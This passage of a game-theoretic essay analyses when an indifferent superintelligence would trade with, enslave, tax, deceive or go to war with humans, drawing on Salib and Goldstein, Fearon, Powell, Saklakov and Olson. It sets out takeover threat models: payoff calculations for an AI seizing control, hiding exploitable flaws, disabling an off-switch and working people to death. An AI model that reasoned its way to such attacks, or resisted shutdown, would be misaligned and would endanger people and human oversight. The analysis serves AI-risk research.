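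Suppose the AI has a separate option to enslave people, which earns it v a round after food, guards and other losses. If taking control uses up no resources and is certain to work, slavery is worth v/(1 − d) and trade is worth 3/(1 − d). The discount factor affects both equally, so the AI prefers slavery whenever v is more than 3, however patient it is.

If taking control does use up resources, patience makes slavery more attractive. The following figures assume that this takes 500:

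| Discount factor | Trade at 3 a round | One attack | Slavery at 2 a round | Slavery at 4 a round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 300 | 5,000 | −300 | −100 |
| 0.999 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| 0.9995 | 6,000 | 5,000 | 3,500 | 7,500 |

The AI in the last row is patient enough to prefer trade to a one-time attack. But it prefers slavery to both if slavery earns 4 a round. An AI that could both enslave people and seize their property would gain even more, because it would also get part of the 5,000.

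An AI that might lose the struggle for control would need a higher return from slavery to prefer it to trade. If it had an even chance of winning and would get nothing if it lost, it would prefer trade unless v was above 6, even if trying to take control used up no resources. The risk of losing protects people only while they have a reasonable chance of winning.

The earlier figures for forced labour show how v could be above or below 3. In the zinc town, the AI gained 20 tonnes a year by hiring miners and 40 by enslaving them. If the 20 tonnes from hiring correspond to the 3 in this game, v is 6. With expensive guards or careless work, slavery brought in 15 tonnes, which would make v 2.25. The repeated game can't show which figure is more realistic.

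Salib and Goldstein do allow for this kind of domination when humans are the masters. In their table for the right not to be deleted, people can exploit an AI, and they gain 500 more by doing so than by leaving it alone. They also argue that giving rights to weak AIs would convincingly show good faith, because people could otherwise dominate those AIs and keep everything they produced instead of sharing the gains through a contract. A superintelligence might reason the same way about people. Salib and Goldstein add in a footnote that even weak AIs might be worth more as trading partners than as servants. That could also be true of people, depending on whether v is below 3.

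### An AI that has outgrown the bargain

Salib and Goldstein concede that an arbitrarily powerful AI would have no reason to cooperate, because it could defeat people almost without loss and would gain little from their work. If the first AI that people considered for rights were this powerful, they write, we would be "dead either way". But they argue that an AI would have to be extremely powerful for this to be true. It would have to win so quickly that people could not even destroy their own resources, have so much computing power and energy that it had no use for help, or both.

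Salib told Filan that superior strength need not lead to conquest, since the United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources without any meaningful military barrier but buys its coffee instead. But in 1954 the CIA helped overthrow Guatemala's elected government, whose land reform had taken land from an American fruit company. The United States didn't annex the country, but it used force to get a government that suited it better, and trade continued afterward.

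An AI with rights could spend its earnings on research or weapons until it no longer needed the bargain. Salib and Goldstein accept this risk because they expect immediate conflict without rights, so in their model rights at worst postpone the conflict. But a later conflict could be much worse if people might have won the earlier one. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped an AI escape control, even if it had not yet harmed anyone. A fine would deter an AI unless its next improvement would make it too powerful for a court to punish.

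Some critics worry that AI rights would make it illegal to shut down a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that they would not, because the law already balances one party's rights against another's and has procedures for limiting them. On this view, an off-switch would be at least as feasible and safe with AI rights as without them. This answers the legal worry, but a system might be clever enough to disable the switch.

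A draft forum post, *From Conflict to Coexistence*, changes the payoffs to reflect how much the two sides depend on each other. If an AI runs supply chains and power grids but people still operate the power plants, peace is worth 3,500 to each side. The AI would get 4,000 by attacking peaceful humans, while humans would get 3,000 by attacking a peaceful AI. Humans would prefer to stay peaceful if the AI did, but they know that it will attack whatever they do. They therefore attack as well, and both sides end up with 500.

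With deeper dependence, each side gets 4,000 from peace and the AI gets 3,000 from a lone attack, so the game becomes a stag hunt. The post then replaces humanity with the company that made the AI. While the AI relies on the company's computers and staff, it gets 1,500 from a lone attack and 4,000 from peace. Once it can survive without them, it gets 5,000 from a lone attack, and conflict is again the only equilibrium. If both sides could foresee this change, backward induction would also threaten peace in the early stage.

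*From Conflict to Coexistence* also models a game between an AI and a state that depends on it, and finds an equilibrium in which each side attacks at random about 77 or 78 per cent of the time. These percentages are the points at which each side would be indifferent between peace and attack, so the AI would do better to keep the peace unless it thought the state was more than 78 per cent likely to attack. This suggests nearly the opposite of the strong bias toward conflict that the post sees in the result. By the same test, peace in this game needs much less trust than it does in Salib and Goldstein's game after 1,667 rounds.

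### Finding the peaceful equilibrium

Even when peace is an equilibrium, the two sides have to reach it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that present training methods prepare models poorly for this. Developers train a model on a fixed collection of text, adjust it with a fixed measure of good answers and test it on fixed sets of questions. People, institutions and other AIs, by contrast, change in response to what the model does.

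Trivedi and colleagues give the example of a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing AI booking systems make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users, and the restaurants' own AIs respond by overbooking. Prices rise to match the apparent demand, and hundreds of people can't get a meal at restaurants that are fully booked but have empty tables, even though each system has done its own job well. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that greater skill at exploiting past patterns may only make other parties change their behaviour faster.

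In a stag hunt, this could be disastrous. A powerful AI might prepare for a possible human attack, and people might take the preparations as a sign that it was about to attack. Trivedi and colleagues also point out that developers can change an AI's behaviour in days, while organisations take months and laws often take longer. People might still be deciding how to respond to the AI's last move when it made the next one.

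The argument is less convincing for a superintelligence than for the systems that companies train today, because a superintelligence would presumably be very good at predicting how people will react. In a theoretical paper, Trivedi and colleagues describe an extreme case of an AI that can predict everything except how others will respond to its own release, but they do not show that a superintelligence would have this weakness.

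Some evidence suggests that AIs can learn to cooperate without being told to. Pricing algorithms that repeatedly compete in the same market have learned, without communicating, to keep prices above the competitive level, which benefits the sellers at their customers' expense. An AI that is good at finding cooperative equilibria might likewise find one with other AIs that harms people.

Trade does seem to make peace more likely among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomized trial, researchers let some Israelis trade Israeli and Palestinian shares, and this made them more likely to vote for peace. But people may vote for peace partly because they have come to like or trust those they trade with, whereas an indifferent AI would keep trading only for what it gained.

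Salib and Goldstein recommend giving AIs rights before they are dangerous, so that they have good reason to expect people to cooperate. This could matter a great deal to an AI that would attack only out of fear. People would learn much less about the AI's intentions than it would learn about theirs, because an AI that is still weak would honour its contracts whether it preferred lasting trade or was waiting until it could take everything.

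## When the best move is not to fight

Contracts are supposed to give an AI something to lose by attacking. Some people also hope that an AI would see a fight with humanity as a bad idea in itself. They often quote the supercomputer in the 1983 film *WarGames*, which concludes that "the only winning move is not to play". In the film, a teenage hacker starts what looks like a computer game, and the American military mistakes it for a Soviet attack. The supercomputer, which is in charge of the missiles, then tries to win the war for real. To stop it, the hacker and the scientist who designed it make it play tic-tac-toe against itself until it learns that good players always draw. It then runs through every nuclear war it can devise and finds no winner in any of them.

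An outside option is what a player gets by staying out of a game altogether. Call its value o, and let v(a) be the average payoff from entering the game and using strategy a, given what the player believes about everyone else. The saying is correct when

o > v(a) for every strategy a.

Staying out of a fight is the best move when it leaves a player better off than fighting would on average. The worst possible outcome isn't enough to decide this, since a fight that would ruin an AI half the time might still be worth starting if victory were valuable enough. Nuclear war is best avoided because a draw leaves everyone dead, whereas a draw in tic-tac-toe leaves both players as they were. This reasoning also assumes that the player can stay out, which a country under attack cannot do.

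### Buying a dollar for two

In 1971, the economist Martin Shubik described a game that people would often do better not to enter. An auctioneer sells a dollar bill to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay their bid and gets nothing. Suppose one person has bid 95 cents and another bids a dollar. The first loses 95 cents by quitting but only 5 cents by winning at $1.05, and the second then faces a similar choice. *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (Conversable Economist, 2011) quotes Shubik's advice to hold the auction at a party, with a large crowd in high spirits, before people start to calculate.

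Calculating doesn't necessarily help once the bidding has started. If bids rise by 5 cents and two people are left, the one who is behind has to add 10 cents to take the lead. Whatever they have already bid is gone, so the raise is worthwhile if

100p > 10,

where p is the probability that the other person now gives up. The condition is the same at 50 cents as at $5. Two people who always think there is a slightly better than 10 per cent chance that the other will quit can therefore go on bidding indefinitely. After twenty raises each, they will have bid about $2 apiece and the auctioneer will collect about $4.

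Staying out earns nothing, which is better than losing $2, but it isn't always the best choice. Someone who opens with 5 cents and is certain to quit when outbid will gain 95 cents if nobody else bids and lose 5 cents otherwise. That is a good bet unless the chance of a second bidder is above 95 per cent. The saying is right for people who expect others to bid and can't rely on themselves to stop.

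Players in a dollar auction are safer when they predict one another correctly. *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* (Ødegaard and Zheng, 2017) proves that no equilibrium gives the auctioneer more than a dollar on average, contrary to Shubik's conjecture. Together, two rational bidders may spend the full value of the prize, but on average they don't spend more. A superintelligence would presumably predict its opponents well, so it would be unlikely to blunder into a ruinous war the way party guests blunder into overbidding. If it started such a war, it would probably expect to gain from it.

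### Restraint that needs company

In a prisoner's dilemma, refusing to fight does worse than attacking, whatever the other side does. If only one side holds back, the other can still destroy it. Not fighting can be the best move only if the payoffs are different, and two quite different games have such payoffs.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, gives figures for a nuclear standoff in which a country can retaliate after a first strike, but less effectively than if it had struck first. A reader of the post proposed another game, called Doomsday, in which any strike by anyone destroys both sides. With a loss of 1,000 standing for destruction, one side's payoffs are:

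| What the other side does | Standoff: strike | Standoff: refrain | Doomsday: strike | Doomsday: refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrains | −2 | 0 | −1,000 | 0 |
| Strikes | −4 | −5 | −1,000 | −1,000 |

In Doomsday, a player can refrain from striking without trusting the other side, because refraining is never worse than striking. If the other side strikes, no choice can save the player.

The standoff is a stag hunt, in which refraining is better only if the other side has more than a one-in-three chance of refraining too. The film contains both games. Before the computer decides that nuclear war is like Doomsday, the generals nearly launch their own missiles because they believe Soviet ones are on the way. If they had been right, restraint would have looked much less wise to them.

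### The race to build superintelligence

Before any superintelligence exists, humans face a game of their own, the race to build one. Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes Doomsday in its title. If that is true, winning the race is no better than losing it, and Yudkowsky and Soares urge everyone to stay out.

Ahrenbach's *More Thoughts on the Human-AGI War* gives the same advice with a different argument. If an AI wants to survive and people might destroy it, each side has a reason to destroy the other first, so people should not create such an AI. Ahrenbach concedes that the game may have other equilibria, and that it would change if people could prove an AI was safe or arrange something like mutually assured destruction, in which each side can retaliate so heavily that neither dares to strike. Mutually assured destruction did develop with nuclear weapons,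 after the mathematician John von Neumann had used game theory to argue for attacking first.

Others reply that rivals won't abstain. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that an arms control agreement would be very unstable because a few months' lead could be decisive and breaking out of it would be too easy. It also quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who points out that a country can own nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. A country that abstained would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that abstaining makes sense only if the chance of doom is well over 50 per cent.

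The post answers with a model. Winning the race safely is worth W, losing to someone who builds safely is worth −W, and doom is worth D, a large negative number. Whoever builds first brings about doom with probability P, and if both sides build, each has an even chance of being first. If the other side pauses, building is worth (1 − P)W + PD, while pausing is worth zero. Pausing is therefore better when

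P > W/(W + |D|).

If doom is only as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 per cent, as Ash says. If doom is nine times as bad, it is 10 per cent, and if doom is 99 times as bad, it is 1 per cent. With W = 100 and D = −900, the game looks like this:

| Chance of doom | Build while the other pauses | Both build | Pause while the other builds | Confidence in the other side needed for pausing |
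|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | −45 | −140 | No amount is enough |
| 20% | −100 | −180 | −260 | 44% |
| 50% | −400 | −450 | −500 | 11% |
| 99% | −890 | −891 | −892 | 0.1% |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma and the others are stag hunts. As the chance of doom approaches certainty, the game turns into Doomsday and trust stops mattering. People who share Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate can therefore follow their advice with hardly any trust in rivals, but anyone whose estimate falls in the middle rows needs some assurance that rivals will pause too.

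The model shows that an agreement could hold, not that one will. The post correctly says that the penalty for losing doesn't affect the threshold, but the penalty does affect how much trust a side needs. If losing were worth −500 instead of −100, a country that put the chance of doom at 20 per cent would have to be 71 per cent sure of its rival, not 44. Aschenbrenner's worry about a secret breakout therefore remains serious, and the post acknowledges that verification is the hard part. Leaders' private interests could also matter. One reader pointed out that a superintelligence might let its builders live more or less forever. An aging leader who cared a great deal about that would set W much higher than the public would.

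### The bargaining range

Once a superintelligence exists, it has to consider whether to fight humans for supremacy. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when war destroys some of what they are fighting over. They could instead agree on a division that roughly matched their chances of winning and keep what the war would have destroyed. Goldstein (2026) applies this reasoning to humans and AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*

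Suppose the two sides are dividing a fixed stock of resources. The AI would win a war with probability p, the winner takes everything, and the war destroys a fraction d. On average,

the AI gets p(1 − d) and humans get (1 − p)(1 − d).

These two amounts are the disagreement point, or what each side gets if bargaining fails. They add up to 1 − d, so a fraction d is left over. Any division that gives each side its disagreement payoff plus some of the remainder is better for both than fighting. These divisions make up the bargaining range.

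If each side wins half the time and war destroys 20 per cent, each expects 40 per cent from fighting. The other 20 per cent is there to be shared, and both sides prefer any split between 40–60 and 60–40 to a war. An AI that wins 99 per cent of the time in a war that destroys 1 per cent expects 98.01 per cent from fighting, and humans expect 0.99 per cent:

| AI's chance of winning | Destroyed by war | AI expects from war | Humans expect from war | Humans' share in a peaceful deal |
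|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% to 60% |
| 90% | 10% | 81% | 9% | 9% to 19% |
| 99% | 20% | 79.2% | 0.8% | 0.8% to 20.8% |
| 99% | 1% | 98.01% | 0.99% | 0.99% to 1.99% |

Peace is still efficient in the last row, because a war would waste 1 per cent of the total that the two sides could have shared. But humans can bargain for only about 1 to 2 per cent, partly because the war would destroy so little. The third row shows that if humans could make even a hopeless war very destructive, an AI that was almost sure to win might still give up a fifth of everything to avoid one.

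The WarGames saying applies to this AI only if it gets at least as much from peace as it expects from war. Suppose it controls 10 per cent of the resources, would win a war half the time, and war would destroy 20 per cent of the resources. It will then fight unless humans hand over at least another 30 per cent. In the last row, they would have to hand over about 88 per cent. The wastefulness of war is therefore a reason for peace, but not for keeping the present division of property. Whether such terms would be good for people is a separate question.

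An AI deciding whether to fight would be restrained by its own losses. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) warn in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that a conflict that harms people may not harm the AIs. An indifferent AI would count wrecked data centers and delayed projects, but not human deaths. If it lost nothing by fighting and would win 99 per cent of the time, it would never offer people more than 1 per cent of what was in dispute, even if the war would kill billions, and people's fear of dying would only make them willing to accept less.

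Keeping the peace also takes resources. The AI would have to negotiate, check that people kept their side of the agreement, and guard against surprises. If this used up 2 per cent of the total resources when a war would destroy only 1 per cent, war would waste less. Goldstein therefore limits the argument to AIs with roughly human-level power, since models of strategic conflict are of little use when one side is as much stronger as people are than ants. A superintelligence might well be too powerful for the argument to apply.

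### When the two sides disagree about who would win

States still sometimes go to war instead of reaching these bargains. Fearon identifies two reasons this could happen even when leaders are rational. A side may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, or it may be unable to make its promises credible.

If the AI thinks it would win with probability p and humans think it would win with a lower probability h, the two sides can expect more from war, in total, than there is to divide. A bargain exists only if

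p − h ≤ d/(1 − d).

When war destroys 20 per cent of what is at stake, the sides can disagree about their chances of winning by up to 25 percentage points and still find a deal. If each thinks it has a 60 per cent chance, each expects 48 per cent from fighting, so a split can satisfy both. If each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance, each expects 56 per cent, which is more than any split can give both. When war destroys only 1 per cent, a disagreement of just over one percentage point is enough to prevent a deal. To reach a deal, a powerful AI that could fight with little destruction would therefore need people to have a very accurate idea of its strength.

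Goldstein gives several reasons to expect the opposite. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war. Nobody has fought such a war, and it might depend more on control of computer networks than of territory. Developers don't understand how their models reach decisions, and models often behave unpredictably in new situations. People may also assume that AIs will always be docile, and so see no need to bargain.

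A superintelligence would probably judge its odds of winning a fight well, but bargaining could still fail if people judged them badly. Suppose the AI would win 99 per cent of the time, people put its chances at 50 per cent, and fighting would destroy 1 per cent of what is at stake. People would demand at least 49.5 per cent, while the AI would offer at most 1.99 per cent. The AI could try to correct their mistake by showing what it could do, but if it planned to use a flaw in the power grid's software, revealing the flaw would let engineers fix it. People might have similar reasons to hide an off-switch. Fearon stresses the incentive to misrepresent because the disagreement would not last if both sides could safely tell the truth and be believed.

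### Promises that a growing AI cannot make

Two sides that fully agree on their chances of winning may still fight if those chances are about to change. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains that a weak side whose power is growing has to buy off its stronger opponent by promising it a good share of future income. If the shift in power is large and fast enough, the rising side "is certain to want to renege" once it becomes strong, so the side that is strong today attacks while it can.

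For example, suppose that humans and an AI are dividing an income of 100 a year for ten years. Today each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war, and a war would destroy 20 per cent of the total income, so each expects 400 from fighting. An equal split would give each of them 500. But next year the AI will have a 99 per cent chance of winning, with only 1 per cent destruction, and it will then leave humans no more than about 2 a year. Even if the AI gave them all of the first year's income, they would get at most 118 in total. The humans would therefore do better to attack now, although both sides would prefer the equal split to a war.

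This is a commitment problem. The AI might sincerely offer an equal split today, but nothing will make it keep its word next year. If there were only two years of income to divide, war would be worth 80 to people and peace could be worth as much as 102, so the AI could buy peace by handing over most of the first year's income. A slower shift would also help. If the AI's chance of winning rose only to 55 per cent, and war remained as destructive, people could count on at least 36 in each later year. Together with the first year's income, that makes 424, more than they would get by fighting.

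Goldstein expects the shift to be large and fast because companies keep adding data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI may improve itself. States have fought over smaller shifts. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons, and some historians think Germany went to war in 1914 partly out of fear of Russia's growing strength. Goldstein therefore recommends limiting how fast AI improves. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's reasoning to states as well, and argues that there is a significant risk that one will attack before a rival can build a superintelligence.

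A bargain can itself change the balance of power. In the 1967 war, Israel and Syria fought over the Golan Heights, high ground that would give whoever held it a military advantage. Goldstein sees the same difficulty in an AI's off-switch. An AI that accepts one becomes weaker and has to trust people not to use it, while people who give up the switch have to trust the AI. Letting the AI improve itself raises a similar problem, since even a limited right to do so makes it somewhat more powerful.

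Fearon thought a bargain might also fail because the thing in dispute is hard to divide. Powell disagrees and treats such cases as commitment problems. If an AI and humans both wanted sole control of the planet, they could hold a lottery that gave the AI a 98.5 per cent chance of winning and humans 1.5 per cent. Both sides would expect to do better than in the war in the table's last row. But an AI that lost the lottery could still win the war, so it would have no reason to accept the result.

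*Freeing Thucydides* suggests that AIs could solve this by negotiating binding deals for countries. The deals would work only if people trusted the AIs that negotiated them. This might help two governments that already trusted their AIs, but it would help much less when one of the parties is an AI that nobody trusts.

Even after a war began, both sides might prefer to limit it. Goldstein gives each side a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. A side that fights totally against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the opponent gets nothing. This is another stag hunt, and restraint is better only if the other side is more than 50 per cent likely to show it too. Human armies have coordinated around obvious boundaries, such as coastlines or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. An AI may have no civilians or cities that humans could spare in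 return for it sparing theirs, and its data centers may be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating boundaries deliberately, perhaps by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica. People could also publish a list that matched each human city with a cluster of the AI's computers they would destroy if it attacked that city. A superintelligence that expected to win quickly might not want any limits.

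### Fear of the off-switch

In Saklakov's model of confrontation, published in January 2026, the AI can either accept some risk of shutdown in each period or seize control, which always succeeds but involves some loss. Saklakov then lets people respond by trusting the AI or trying to shut it down first. Each side knows what the other stands to gain, but the model doesn't include bargaining.

Peace requires that the AI would lose by attacking people who trusted it. Mutual trust is then an equilibrium, since the AI has no reason to fight and people have no reason to give up the benefits it provides. If the AI would gain by attacking, people expect an attack and try to act first, and conflict follows. Saklakov also rules out peace when the AI would neither gain nor lose. This seems too strict, because mutual trust is still an equilibrium if the AI gains nothing by attacking, though people would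 be unwise to rely on it.

The condition depends on how nervous people are. Suppose a takeover would lose the AI 30 times what it earns in a period, and that its discount factor is 0.99. Seizing control is then worth 69 periods' earnings:

| Risk of shutdown in each period | Value of staying under human control | The AI's better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 83 | Stay peaceful |
| 0.45% | 69 | Roughly equal |
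| 1% | 50 | Seize control |

People would be right to trust this AI, and would give it a reason to attack if they were inclined to shut it down. Saklakov keeps the AI's incentive to attack fixed in the game, but notes that it would grow if the AI expected people to strike. Reassuring a dangerous AI might therefore prevent a war. But depending on this would be reckless, because an AI that also wanted a resource such as zinc might attack people who had no intention of switching it off.

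Saklakov recommends giving the AI values that make harming people extremely unattractive to it, but an AI with those values would no longer be indifferent. For an AI that stays indifferent, the losses from a takeover have to be practical, such as destroyed equipment or a real chance of failure. It is hard to see how people could pre-empt an AI whose takeover always succeeds, except by acting before it is ready.

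### Barnett's case for compromise

Matthew Barnett, of the AI startup Mechanize, thinks that AIs with different goals from ours would probably compromise with us. Commenting on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024), Barnett appealed to a view common among social scientists, that war is usually costlier, riskier and more wasteful than trade for rational parties that are well enough informed and can negotiate. Barnett accepts that uncertainty, commitment problems and indivisible goods can make such parties fight, but sees no good reason to expect these problems between humans and AI. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that uncertainty and commitment problems are especially likely. That paper grew partly out of an online exchange between Barnett and the researcher Wei Dai.

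Barnett's argument is persuasive for an AI that could lose. A takeover plan might fail, and each additional accomplice would make exposure more likely. An AI with an even chance of winning a war that destroyed 20 per cent of all resources could gain up to 20 per cent of the original total by making a deal instead, and it would avoid the risk of losing.

The economist Garett Jones makes a similar argument from the fact that powerful countries today mostly trade with weak ones. *AGI & War* replies that an AI that could do people's work would lose much less by killing them than a human conqueror would. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) adds that the same amount of damage by people becomes a smaller fraction of an AI's output as the AI grows more capable. If people could destroy ten power stations, they would threaten 20 per cent of the output of an AI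 with fifty stations, but only 1 per cent of the output of an AI with a thousand. In these ways an AI can move from the first row of the bargaining table to the last.

Mohseni also cites Barnett's argument that an AI has less reason to harm people once it no longer needs them. The AI might still want their land, but Barnett's better answer is that people could offer it in a bargain, and the AI would get it without a war.

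This answer is correct in the model, even for an AI that wins 99 per cent of the time. But such an AI gains at most 1 per cent of the total by choosing peace, so a small perceived risk could outweigh the gain. Suppose it accepts a deal that leaves people with only 0.99 per cent, but thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that they will use their share to build a rival AI that takes everything. Peace is then worth 0.98 × 99.01, or about 97.0 per cent, while war is worth 98.01 per cent. The AI would attack, even though people had offered it the best terms they could rationally accept. They could change its mind by giving up the means to build a rival, but only if it could verify that they had.

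## Taking a share instead of everything

An AI that people can no longer resist may gain more by taking part of what they produce every year than by taking everything once, because people stop producing much once they expect to lose it all. Economists have used this reasoning to explain why some tyrants do less damage than others, and Thompson applies it to superintelligence.

### Bandits who settle down

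In China in the 1920s, warlords seized territory, taxed it heavily and kept much of the proceeds. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, was known for fighting roving bandits. Most people under his rule apparently preferred him to the bandits, although he robbed them continually and the bandits soon moved on. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, explains that roving bandits have little reason to leave anything behind, while a bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can collect every year, and so gains by leaving people enough to make work worthwhile. He also has a reason to stop others from killing or maiming the taxpayers. Olson compares the settled bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, though ranchers also send cattle to slaughter.

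This ruler raises its share until raising it further would reduce the amount it receives. Suppose the zinc town mines 105 tonnes a year if the AI takes 20 per cent, 100 if it takes 40 per cent and 76 if it takes half. The AI then gets 21, 40 or 38 tonnes, so it chooses 40 per cent. It will also invest in some improvements. Since it receives 40 per cent of any extra zinc, a new pump has to produce at least 2.5 tonnes for every tonne the AI spends on it. The AI wouldn't build a pump that produced only two tonnes for every tonne spent, even though the pump would benefit the town.

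Olson thinks the Bourbon kings of France, the Habsburg kings of Spain and eventually the Roman Empire all collected about as much tax as they could. Rulers spent less of it on palaces than on armies and conquests, for which they always wanted more. An AI that made paperclips would also always want more resources.

Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that the theory treats a settled bandit roughly as a profit-seeking business, which poorly describes Stalin or Mao. This is a serious problem for a theory of human dictators, but it matters less for an indifferent AI, which has no pride or grudges to make it ruin people even when doing so leaves it worse off.

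### Courts and exits

Thompson starts with the AI described earlier, which buys zinc because it expects a government to punish theft. Thompson then removes people's protections from the example one at a time.

An AI could still get away with small thefts under the threat of punishment, because people will punish a theft only if tolerating it would be worse for them. Suppose taking all the town's zinc would do people 80 units of harm, and punishing the AI would do them 30. Their threat to punish that theft is believable. But if the AI stole a quarter of the zinc at a time, each theft would do only 20 units of harm, and people who judged each one separately would let it go. Thompson accepts that people might tolerate some theft by AIs, just as societies tolerate some crime.

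In the next case, the AI is too strong for any government but has equally strong neighbours. If it takes everything, people move some of their mining to a neighbour's territory and never come back. A patient AI therefore takes only a share, leaving people enough to make moving unattractive. It has this reason to hold back only if the neighbour would take less, since otherwise people would gain nothing by moving. Thompson suggests that the neighbour might want less zinc, be kinder or be better at stealing.

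The protection is also uneven, because miners can take their skills and some of their tools with them but not the ore under the town. An AI that mainly wanted the ore might prefer that they leave. Thompson also notes that AIs could collude, leaving people with nowhere better to flee to.

### When a yearly tax brings in more

Thompson then considers a single AI that people can neither punish nor escape. It never trades, because it can tax people for zinc instead of paying for it. It chooses between taxing people every year and taking everything at once.

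Let S be the gain from taking everything once, T the yearly tax, and s what ruined subjects yield in each later year. With a discount factor of d, taxation is worth T/(1 − d) and taking everything is worth S + ds/(1 − d). Taxation is at least as good when

T/(1 − d) ≥ S + ds/(1 − d).

Multiplying by 1 − d gives T ≥ S − dS + ds, which rearranges to

d(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The right side is what the AI gives up this year by taxing instead of taking everything. The left side is how much more a thriving town, valued at S, would be worth next year than a ruined one, discounted to the present. The same condition applies to skimming, where s is what the AI still gets after people have left.

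Suppose S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10. Then 90d has to be at least 60, so d must be at least two thirds, or about 0.67:

| Discount factor | Taxing every year | Taking everything at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 110 |
| 0.67 | 120 | 120 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 190 |
| 0.99 | 4,000 | 1,090 |

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can keep backups and has no natural lifespan. It might even limit its own powers, perhaps by fixing the tax rate, so that people would invest more. Olson doubts that anyone can fully trust such promises, since an absolute ruler can overrule any judge who tries to enforce them.

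### What could make a patient AI impatient

Rulers become roving bandits again when they don't expect to last. Olson explains that a king who cares only about the coming year will seize anything worth more than a year's tax on it, so subjects have good reason to mean it when they say "long live the king". An AI that never aged wouldn't need a successor, but it might still have enemies. If it had a 40 per cent chance each year of losing the town to a rival, its discount factor would be below 0.6, and in the example above it would take everything now. A resistance strong enough to threaten the AI but too weak to defeat it could therefore make things worse.

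Fast growth has a similar effect. Even an AI that cared about the next century as much as about today might prefer a tonne of zinc now if it could turn that tonne into two by next year. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses American data on what each industry buys from the others to estimate that a fully automated economy with 2017 production methods could double its physical output about once a year. If the AI could reinvest the town's wealth at that rate, it would discount next year's zinc by half, and taking everything would be worth 110 to it, compared with 80 from taxation. If doubling took two years, d would be about 0.71 and taxation would be worth slightly more. Growth would eventually slow, but the AI might have taken everything from the town by then.

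The same question comes up with whales and fish. In 1973, Colin Clark of the University of British Columbia argued that a sole owner "might actually prefer extermination to conservation", because money from the catch could grow faster than the animals bred. *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource* (Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, 1979) found that extinction could be profitable when the interest rate was above the species' growth potential, but only if the initial stock was small. Later researchers calculated fishing effort more carefully and reached a conclusion contrary to Clark's, according to the University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007). Sole ownership therefore doesn't always lead to extinction, but no human population doubles in a year, so an AI with investments that did would have an unusually strong reason to take everything at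 once.

Some researchers have proposed building shortsighted AIs because such AIs might be less likely to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns against this, and an AI with d = 0.5 would strip the town in the example above. But Saklakov's model supports the proposal. If the risk of shutdown is 1 per cent per period and a takeover would lose the AI 30 periods' earnings, the AI seizes power when d is 0.99, as in the earlier example, but stays under human control when d is 0.98.

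Saklakov models an AI deciding whether to seize power, while Thompson models one that already has it. A shortsighted AI would be less likely to take control but more destructive if it had control. The proposal therefore looks better than Thompson allows, unless people hand such an AI power.

### A patient owner

Thompson says enslavement is the same case, with an owner in place of a ruler. A patient owner would give slaves food, education and medical care whenever this increased what it could get from them over time, and would avoid torture that reduced their output. Forced labour in the zinc town brought in 40 tonnes a year, the same as the tax here, so the owner would need to be as patient as the ruler.

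However, an owner can take more than Olson's ruler. The ruler stops at 40 per cent because people mine less when taxes are higher, but slaves are not free to mine less. If close surveillance let the AI extract 60 tonnes after guarding and subsistence, it would keep the town going as long as d was at least 40/90, or about 0.44. Extracting more from people would make them more likely to survive as a group, because they would be worth more to the AI alive.

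Thompson concludes that an owner's self-interest protects slaves from gratuitous cruelty. This protection is limited, because cruelty that raises output is not gratuitous. Fenoaltea found that fear can be effective in work that depends more on effort than on care.

Patience also gives the AI a reason to preserve its workforce, but not necessarily the individual miners. Suppose the AI could get 40 tonnes a year indefinitely from healthy miners, or 70 a year by working them so hard that they all died after five years. It would keep them healthy if d was above about 0.84. But if it could bring in a new workforce for 100 tonnes every five years, it would average 50 tonnes a year, and even an extremely patient owner would work the miners to death. It would also have no reason to feed miners who were too old to work, whereas miners who were only taxed could feed their own parents.

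### Payment for goods that do not exist yet

In Thompson's last case, an AI has only one chance to take people's zinc, so it has no future taxes to protect. But it can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, so people can limit their mining to what they need and offer to mine more if the AI pays first.

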